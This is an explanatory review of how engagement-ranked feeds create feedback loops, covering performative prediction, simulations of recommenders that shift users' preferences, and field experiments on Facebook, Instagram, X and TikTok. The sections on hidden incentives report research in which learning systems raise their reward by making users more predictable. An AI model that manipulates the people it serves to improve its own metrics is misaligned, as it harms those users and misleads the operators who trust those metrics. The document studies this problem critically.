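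Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed set of data. With performative predictions the data depend on θ too, so Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a record of a user and what the user did, ℓ is the loss, and E means the average. D(θ) is the distribution of records that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the behavior they are measured against. Normal retraining ignores this and fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

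θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

In an example adapted from the paper, a group of users would click on 60 percent of cooking videos if the model had no influence on them. For every 10 percentage points the model's prediction is above 50 percent, the feed shows more cooking videos and the real click rate rises by 3 percentage points.

| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate |
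|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 60% | 63% |
| Third | 63% | 63.9% |
| Fourth | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| After many more | 64.3% | 64.3% |

At 64.3 percent, retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its calibration is exactly 1, so an engineer who compares predictions with outcomes will find nothing wrong, even though the model has raised the users' click rate by 4.3 points.

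However, the stable model doesn't have the lowest performative risk. If a model predicted 75 percent, users would click 67.5 percent of the time. The prediction is too high, but the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225 because the users have become more predictable. A system that could minimize performative risk directly would therefore exaggerate its predictions to change users' behavior.

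Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too sharply to changes in the model. Large neural networks don't meet the first condition, so the proof doesn't cover today's ranking models. A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods that search for a stable point reach the highest possible risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that predictions can also be self-defeating. For example, a feed that shows too many cooking videos because a user liked a few may put the user off cooking.

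### When a system gains from changing its users

A recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Suppose a news service correctly predicts the clicks of 1,000 partisans 90 percent of the time and those of 1,000 moderates 60 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If the stories it shows drive away half of the moderates, its accuracy rises to 80 percent, even though it predicts each group no better than before.

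In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when training will lead a model to exploit its ability to change its users. A model that learns only from the next click may change its users by accident, but its training doesn't reward it for changes that lead to more clicks later. They found that this protection is fragile.

In one experiment, researchers had a program play a game against its own past. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's points should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These programs often cooperated, because those with the best scores tended to be the ones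 that had cooperated in the round before, and copying them made cooperation more common.

In a simulated news recommender, the same selection made users' interests change faster and further, but only when the programs predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing an article increased interest in similar ones, its results don't show how easily real people's interests change. They also tried moving programs between groups of users so that no program would benefit from its own earlier influence, which worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

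Companies also select among models when they keep the version that does best in an A/B test. In principle, this could favor models that make users more predictable, even if each model trains only on the next click. Longer tests, which companies need for other reasons, give such a change in users more time to improve a model's results.

Some recommenders explicitly pursue long-term engagement using reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize rewards over many steps. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared this with training for immediate engagement, using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. They scored the recommended items separately by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random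 feed.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users toward preferences that made their choices easier to predict. The choices users ended up making would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The third version's objective penalized choices that would score badly under the other two sets of preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but their own figures show a 30 percent drop.

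All of this evidence on incentives comes from simulation. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' preferences increases the system's reward, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. They also use a random feed as the baseline for how preferences would change naturally, which is debatable because people don't develop their tastes by watching random videos. The simulations show that a system can learn to shift preferences without anyone intending it, but they don't measure how often this happens on real feeds or how large the effect is.

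### The creator loop

People who post for an audience watch which of their posts do well and make more like them. In the earlier example, post A was more likely to get a like (0.10 against 0.06) and post B was more likely to get a reply (0.03 against 0.01). A higher weight for replies moves B up the feed and gives creators a reason to write more posts like it. After some months, there may be many more posts like B and fewer like A, even for users who never reply to anything.

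Facebook's News Feed is the best-known case. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. It argued that talking with people one knows is better for well-being than passively scrolling. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the change as giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers and small pages.

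In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published details from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. In those documents, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face 5, and a significant comment 30. The points were adjusted for how close the two people were. If B's replies count as significant comments, these weights give B a score of 0.06 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.96, while A gets 0.40.

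According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed the shift to the ranking change. The researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

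Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed. This is true but doesn't address the researchers' complaint, which was about how parties and publishers had changed their posts. One of Facebook's engineering executives more or less conceded that the loop exists, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

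The party's estimate is still weak evidence of the size of the effect. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning, and there was no comparison group of parties under the old ranking.

Better evidence that creators respond to ranking comes from a case where the effect was beneficial. In the Google test of exploration, the exploration group's videos had a growing advantage, and Su and colleagues found that it grew because creators in that group later made more videos that found an audience. A company can therefore also use the creator loop to get more of what it wants, if it rewards the right thing.

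### The proxy loop

A feed could go wrong by taking clicks as proof of what people want, even if users and creators never changed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied, when the guest may have wanted the host to take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. The impulsive one reacts to the current item and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content. When the impulse is absent, the deliberate one decides whether to stay. It values each item at v on average and gives up W, the value of doing something else, for each item the user watches. After each item, it is still interested in continuing with probability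 q.

A session then has two parts. The user gains v − W per item for as long as the deliberate interest lasts, which is 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. After that, impulse keeps the user scrolling for another p ÷ (1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

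If the benefit is negative, the deliberate side decides not to open the app. The table uses W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 items | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.93 | 14 items | 7 |
| More impulse | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 items | 1 |
| Still more impulse | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 items | about 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 items | 0 |

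In the second and third rows, sessions grow from 10 items to 14. An A/B test that measures session length would score the two changes equally, even though one helps the user and the other takes away most of the benefit. If the company keeps adding impulse, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. This fits the familiar pattern that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

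Impulse isn't always bad in the model, since gripping content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose q stays at 0.90 and each item's value rises with impulse, from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, with sessions of 11 items and a benefit of 6. The company gets the longest sessions at p = 0.9, with almost 19 items and a benefit to the user of about zero. More engagement means happier users up to p = 0.5 and less happy users beyond it, but the company can't tell from session length where that point lies.

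Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, but ranking by engagement can still favor posts that people click on impulsively and don't value. A feedback loop forms when the ranking model trains on these clicks and then selects more posts that provoke them. Correcting for a post's position in the feed doesn't help, because the users really did see and click on these posts. The company needs other information about what people value, such as surveys.

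The model is simple, and some of its assumptions are disputable. One is that the preferences of a user's deliberate side are the real ones, but people sometimes make plans they don't enjoy and are glad to be distracted from them. Another is that users know how much good a typical visit does them. If they overestimate it, they'll keep coming back to an app that makes them worse off, and the company won't get the warning that a sudden exit would give.

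### A model of popularity and extreme news

D'Ignazi and colleagues built a model of how a popularity ranking can spread extreme political news, and tested it on people. A first version appeared in October 2025. In the model, each user and each article has one of five positions, from extreme left to extreme right. The model assumes that people click more on articles near the top, that they prefer articles that share their views, and that those with extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read.

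Each click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds η more. A setting, λ, controls how much the ranking reduces the influence of people from other political groups (left, center or right). At λ = 0 everyone gets the same list, and at λ = 1 each group's list depends only on its own members.

The researchers tested the assumptions by showing 432 Americans lists of ten articles about the same event in random order. Moving up one place made an article about 9 percent more likely to get a click, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get one as the bottom article. People with extreme views picked articles matching their own position about 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, and people in the center did so about twice as often as expected. About half of those with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 percent of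 the others.

This last difference matters a lot when η is large. Suppose 100 people with extreme views click on an extreme article and 100 moderates click on a moderate one, and 50 of the first group and 35 of the second also like or share the article they clicked on. If only clicks count, both articles have 100 points. If each like or share adds η = 100 points, the extreme article has 5,100 and the moderate one 3,600. The extreme article rises in the ranking, and moderates on the same side then find it near the top of their list.

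In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with every click. Half of the lists ranked articles by clicks alone and were the same for everyone (η = 0, λ = 0). The other half were separate for each political group and gave a large reward for likes and shares (η = 100, λ = 1). Under the second system, left- and right-leaning people clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 percent less on centrist ones, while the clicks of people in the center hardly changed.

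Since the experiment changed both settings together, it can't show how much each contributed. In the simulations, both pushed clicks toward the extremes, and separate lists did more to widen the gap between left and right. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because everyone who used a list influenced the people who used it later. The independent units are therefore the 24 lists, with only three for each combination of topic and ranking. D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped successive clicks to account for this influence and got the same pattern, but three lists per combination are too few for a test that treats each list as one result.

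The feedback loop would stop if any step in it failed. Rewarding likes and shares gives the articles of people with extreme views an advantage only if those people are more active than others, and a high rank brings extra clicks only if people pay attention to the order of the list. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest looking for weaker effects on Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky, where activity seems to be less concentrated at the extremes or the ranking works differently.

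The experiment also left out much of what happens in a real feed. Participants had to click on one of ten articles about a controversial topic, so they couldn't scroll on to another subject or close the app. They said whether they would like or share an article but didn't send it to anyone. The researchers measured what people read but not what they believed afterwards. They think the effect could be stronger on real platforms, where people can comment and react many times, but it could just as well be weaker where politics is a small part of the feed.

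### How much comes from users' own demand

The main argument against blaming the ranking is that people choose partisan and extreme material themselves. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook, which found that users' own choices reduced their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking did. In a 2023 study of Google Search that they also cite, people engaged with more partisan news than the search engine had shown them. In their own first experiment, people also preferred articles from their own side, even when the order was random.

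This argument is strong against the claim that algorithms create the demand for extreme news out of nothing, but weaker against feedback loops, which depend on existing demand. A ranking that rewards likes and shares takes content that active users moderately prefer and places it high for everyone in their group. The second experiment assigned people to lists at random, so the extra 20 percent of clicks came from the ranking system and not from differences in what people wanted beforehand.

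Users' choices on a live platform are also hard to interpret as purely their own preferences. If a feed has shown someone partisan news for years, it may have partly created their taste for it, but a study of today's clicks would treat that taste as entirely the user's own. Or the person may have chosen that feed and those accounts because they already had the taste. Separating the two explanations requires changing the ranking for randomly chosen people on a real platform and measuring the effects.

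## Measured effects of engagement ranking on users

Several research teams have changed the ranking for randomly chosen users on real platforms, with differing results. On Facebook and Instagram, three months without the usual ranking had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X, seven weeks with the usual ranking moved some opinions to the right. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the Facebook and Instagram experiments only removed ranking for people who had used it for years, while the X experiment also turned it on for people who had been without it.

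### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of users' feeds. They changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers from September 24 to December 23 and surveyed all the volunteers about politics before and after the vote.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some volunteers a feed with the newest posts first. These volunteers spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The new feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings toward their own political side and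 the other side.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a similar test in which researchers removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about current events, though the loss of knowledge may not hold for all users. Their beliefs and opinions didn't detectably change.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of the echo chamber by demoting all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, for a random half of its 23,377 participants. The comparison group saw an average of 267 posts a day, including 143 from like-minded sources. The group with the demotion saw an average of 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. The table adds figures for the other two experiments, taken from *A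 Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

| Share of Facebook feed | Usual ranking | Newest first | No reshares | Like-minded sources demoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| From the other political side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

Even the largest of these changes had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with little digital experience, and none was statistically significant.

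The smallest change in affective polarization that the experiment could reliably detect was reported as 0.019 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). Surveys usually ask how warmly people feel about each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. If one standard deviation is about 25 degrees, the limit is roughly half a degree. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the long-term rise in the United States at 0.6 degrees a year. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect too small to notice in one person but equal to about nine months of the national trend.

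One likely reason for the null results is that politics is a minor part of Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7 percent. People also get information elsewhere, and some volunteers replaced one ranked feed with another. According to Iyer, volunteers whose feeds showed the newest posts first spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok and 5.63 more on YouTube over the whole period.

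The volunteers in the study of reshares weren't typical Facebook users. Iyer reports that only 1.3 percent of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and that the comparison group used Facebook 73 percent more than the average American user. The researchers weighted their results to correct for known differences like these, but they couldn't correct for unknown ones.

A more specific problem is that Facebook changed its ranking during the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate data set from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news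 views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

Suppose the emergency changes caused that whole drop. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 59, and without the changes it would have contained about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). The difference would then shrink from 41 percent to 22 percent. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. But for part of the time, the usual ranking clearly showed volunteers unusually little untrustworthy content, so the comparison may understate the effects of Facebook's ordinary feed.

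Meta's role in the project also drew criticism. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as its observer, as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner still called the studies rigorous, and Meta could not block publication.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment run without X's help. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. The results cover 4,965 people.

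Of these, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
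| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). If this effect were fully reversible, switching the algorithm off would have moved them by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of only about 0.045, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

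Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty. The X and Facebook experiments therefore had the same result on the measure they most clearly share. The new finding is about opinions on current issues, which are probably easier to change than feelings about the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the ranked one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but ranking barely increased their share, from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7 percent of the chronological feed to 11.3 percent of the ranked one, while those from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent.

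People who switched to this feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. As a result, their chronological feeds would have contained about 24 posts by conservative accounts in every 100, compared with about 15 for people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points, or 60 percent. Switching the algorithm off at this point does not remove the additional posts, because the user still follows the accounts.

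This could also explain the null results at Meta. Facebook's volunteers had used its ranked feed for years before the experiment, so when their feeds became chronological, they still followed any accounts the ranking had led them to.

The experiment shows directly that switching the algorithm on changes whom people follow. It doesn't show that the new accounts changed users' opinions, because the accounts weren't randomly assigned and seven weeks of ranked posts could have had the same effect. Extending this explanation to Facebook is conjecture, because people there often follow friends and relatives they know from elsewhere, and the 2020 experiments never switched the ranking on for people unused to it.

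The asymmetry could also come from differences between the users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to remove such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. The effects seem to come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure. The researchers also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had used the assigned feed, and about 85 percent said they had.

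The experiment on X can't distinguish a deliberate preference for conservative content from a by-product of ranking for engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests the simpler explanation that the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which happened to be more conservative in that country and year. The same kind of ranking might push the other way in another country.

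X has since replaced the 2023 algorithm with a transformer, so the percentages describe a system that no longer exists. The mechanism may well still operate, because it only requires a feed that shows people posts from accounts they don't follow and lets them follow those accounts.

### Angry posts that users don't want

Another approach is to leave people's feeds alone and study what the ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

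The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17).

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. At least for politics, this is good evidence for the proxy loop, in which a model learns from clicks that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

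Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward the user's own side fell while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same, which suggests that people dislike political abuse mostly when it is aimed at their own side.

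The audit measured people's immediate reactions to single tweets, which they may forget by the next day. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the ranking may already have influenced whom people followed and what authors wrote. If so, the true effect on content would be larger than the audit suggests.

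### Misinformation on X

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (September 2026), Li and Gao traced an advantage for unreliable sources to the value function. Because it is a weighted sum, a higher probability of one action can offset a lower probability of another. With Twitter's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, an increase of 27 percentage points in like probability offsets a decrease of one point in reply probability. Li and Gao regard likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. A post that is likely to draw few thoughtful reactions can therefore still score well if it is likely to draw many instant ones.

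Researchers studied 40 million posts about the 2024 US election and judged credibility by the websites that posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4 percent on posts linking to high-credibility ones.

The rest of the argument comes from a simulation. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking model on a small scale, fitted it to the election data, and tried other value functions. Their preferred version multiplies the usual score by a gate:

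score = weighted sum × σ((S − θ) ÷ c)

S is the part of the weighted sum that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate closes. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a post at the threshold keeps half its score. Low-credibility sources' share of all exposure fell by 5 percent with a threshold of 1 and by about 8 percent with a threshold of 2. Changing the weights worked much worse, and 74.3 percent of the 2,083 sets of weights helped the low-credibility sources. X's 2026 weights made no significant difference.

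The study's title overstates its findings. On the real platform, an average low-credibility post got about a third as many views as a high-credibility one. The gate puts unreliable sources, which were already behind, further behind, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing the gap. They explain why such sources do better than they would under a stricter rule, and take the claim that misinformation spreads faster from earlier research.

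The advantage also looks small. Likes and reposts supply about 14 percent of a low-credibility post's score and 12 percent of a high-credibility post's, based on the average predictions Li and Gao report. A gate could therefore remove little, which is consistent with the modest 5 to 8 percent.

Li and Gao's division between instant and thoughtful reactions is also debatable. A furious reply takes more effort than a like, but it needn't involve much thought, and the gate would reward a post that provokes hundreds of them. When Li and Gao looked at individual claims instead of sources, the gate demoted posts slightly less if a language model had rated them misleading. They found the same for posts that X's volunteer fact-checkers had annotated, and they state that the gate doesn't detect misinformation.

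### Rabbit holes

A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that leads a user from ordinary content to a stream of extreme or harmful content. Researchers often look for rabbit holes by setting up test accounts that behave like a particular kind of user.

Amnesty International published two major studies of TikTok, in 2023 and 2025. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, summarizes them as showing that the For You feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into depressive and suicidal content. In some cases, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents who said the feed had worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm.

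Dittmer calls the studies "our research" and campaigns for stricter rules, so her summary is not neutral. TikTok disputes the findings and points to its safety rules and user controls. In November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary conclusion similar to Amnesty's.

Test accounts are good evidence of how a recommender will respond to a given pattern of behavior. If an account can reach suicidal content within an hour, so can a child who behaves the same way. But the accounts can't show how many children do behave that way. A test account might watch every sad video to the end and skip everything else. A real teenager might watch some of the sad ones, then a football clip, then put the phone down, which would give the feed a much weaker signal. A test account also can't become depressed, so the evidence of harm comes from the interviews. These show that some families blame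 the feed, but they can't show what would have happened to the same teenagers without it.

Real users can differ greatly from assumed ones, as the debate about YouTube shows. Studies recounted by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. This suggests that many were looking for such videos, whereas critics had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading people step by step to political extremism. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what fits their views.

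A controlled bot can help separate the recommender's effect from that of the user's own choices. The bot copies a real person's viewing history and then clicks only on recommendations. If the person goes on to watch more extreme videos than the bot, the person's choices are the more likely cause, and if the bot watches more extreme videos, the recommender is the more likely cause.

This method counts a subscription as the user's own choice, but an earlier recommendation may have led to it. In the X experiment, the ranking changed whom people followed within seven weeks. The same may not happen on YouTube to the same extent, but a study that begins with current subscriptions can't rule it out. The YouTube findings also concern politics, so they provide little evidence about how TikTok affects a 13-year-old who is already sad.

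### Ranking, social media use and well-being

Experiments on real feeds have so far found no effect of ranking on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction from switching X's algorithm on or off. Stray and colleagues tested replacement rankings for six months among 9,386 users and also found no effect on well-being.

The X experiment and the study by Stray and colleagues provide useful evidence about adults but little about teenagers watching short videos on their phones, the focus of most of the concern. The average participant in the X experiment was about 50 years old, and Stray and colleagues studied only adults who used social media on a desktop computer.

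Much of the public argument is about a different question, whether people would be better off without social media. Experiments on that question ask people to deactivate their accounts, which removes the ranking along with everything else:

effect of leaving = effect of losing the ranking + effect of losing the rest

Leaving Facebook removes the ranked feed, but it also removes advertising and messages from friends, and it frees time for other activities. If leaving makes someone happier, a chronological feed might give them most of that benefit or none of it. An experiment could separate the effect of ranking from the other effects by randomly assigning people to a ranked feed, a chronological feed or no account. The separation would be imperfect because a chronological feed also reduces the time people spend on the platform.

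Deactivation seems to have some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization, though the largest change was in people's exposure to news that explained their own side's views. Iyer describes two such tests from the 2020 project, one with 19,857 people on Facebook and one with 15,585 on Instagram. The researchers had a random part of each group leave the platform for six weeks. Leaving Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

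Gauthier and colleagues connect their results to the finding that leaving a platform has political effects while switching off its ranking has none. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow, while someone who leaves does not, which would explain the difference. But people who leave also lose everything else on the platform, and that would explain it equally well.

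### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of each network's users, so, like A/B tests, they miss effects that reach users through other people. For example, Iyer notes that volunteers with a chronological feed still saw posts by people who had found their news in ranked feeds.

An experiment that changes individual users' feeds measures only the effect of a person's own feed on their attitudes. Changing the whole platform would add the effect of everyone else's feeds. If a person's own feed has an effect of 0.02 standard deviations and everyone else's feeds have an effect of 0.10, the experiment would measure 0.02, but changing the platform would have an effect of 0.12, six times as large.

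The value of b in this example is invented, because nobody has measured it. There is good evidence that b isn't zero, since creators respond to what a ranking rewards. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect their replacement rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them. It is still conjecture that b is large, or even has the same sign as a. A purely chronological network would reward people for posting as often as possible, which could make feeds worse in ways that no experiment on a few volunteers would reveal.

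The experiment's length is also a limitation. Three months of a different feed can't undo ten years of the old one, and Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture cumulative effects. They looked for larger effects among younger people and newer users, who have had less time to form habits, and found none. This is some evidence against the idea that long use had made everyone else's views harder to change.

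Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a ranking harms 2 percent of users by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, which is about the smallest change in polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could detect. On a network of a billion people, that ranking would seriously harm 20 million.

Researchers can find such a group if they know whom to look for and have enough participants. Two percent of 23,377 participants is about 470, or 235 on each side of the comparison, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.26 standard deviations. In the smaller half of the X experiment, which had 1,206 people, 2 percent is 24. With 12 on each side, researchers would often miss even a difference of a full standard deviation.

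The 272 subgroup tests at Facebook make it less likely that reducing like-minded posts had a large political effect on any of the tested groups. But those groups were based on characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, and none of the tests covered people who are already depressed, who are most at risk from a stream of depressive videos. Amnesty's test accounts and interviews make it plausible that some of these people are seriously harmed. The number of people harmed and how much of the harm comes from the ranking are unknown.

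Experiments on depressed teenagers would face an ethical limit. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts rather than increasing them because they didn't want to risk making anyone more extreme. Researchers have even stronger reasons not to show depressed teenagers more videos about suicide, so they can only test the effect of removing such videos. That test could miss lasting harm, since turning off the ranking on X didn't reverse its effects.

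## Ranking for goals other than engagement

Most of the experiments so far compared the usual ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. A service can also keep its ranking and change what it ranks for, by adding terms to the value function:

score = E + a × survey answer + r × return + q × quality − d × divisiveness + b × bridging

E is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions, and the letters are weights that people at the company choose. The terms differ in the data they need, how quickly a server can compute them, and how easily creators can manipulate them.

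### Asking users

With X's August weights, post A scored 0.10 and post B scored 0.18. Suppose the probability that the user would call a post worth their time is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. If we add a times this probability to each score, with a set to 0.3, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.24, so A moves above B.

Few people answer surveys, so the service has to predict most of the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook does this for short videos. Each day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers, mainly from the like, share and watch-time predictions that the large model already makes, so it adds little computation. Its output is one more input to the value function.

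Facebook's earlier rules were right 48.3 percent of the time when they marked a video as a true interest, compared with 63.2 percent for the new model. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta doesn't define total engagement or say how long the tests ran, but the result at least shows that a survey term in the ranking needn't reduce engagement.

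The choice of question probably helped, because people are likely to watch videos that match their interests. Facebook has asked other questions, such as whether a post is good or bad for the world. An internal analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to strike users as bad for the world, so ranking by that answer would probably be worse for engagement than ranking by interest. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describes the analysis.

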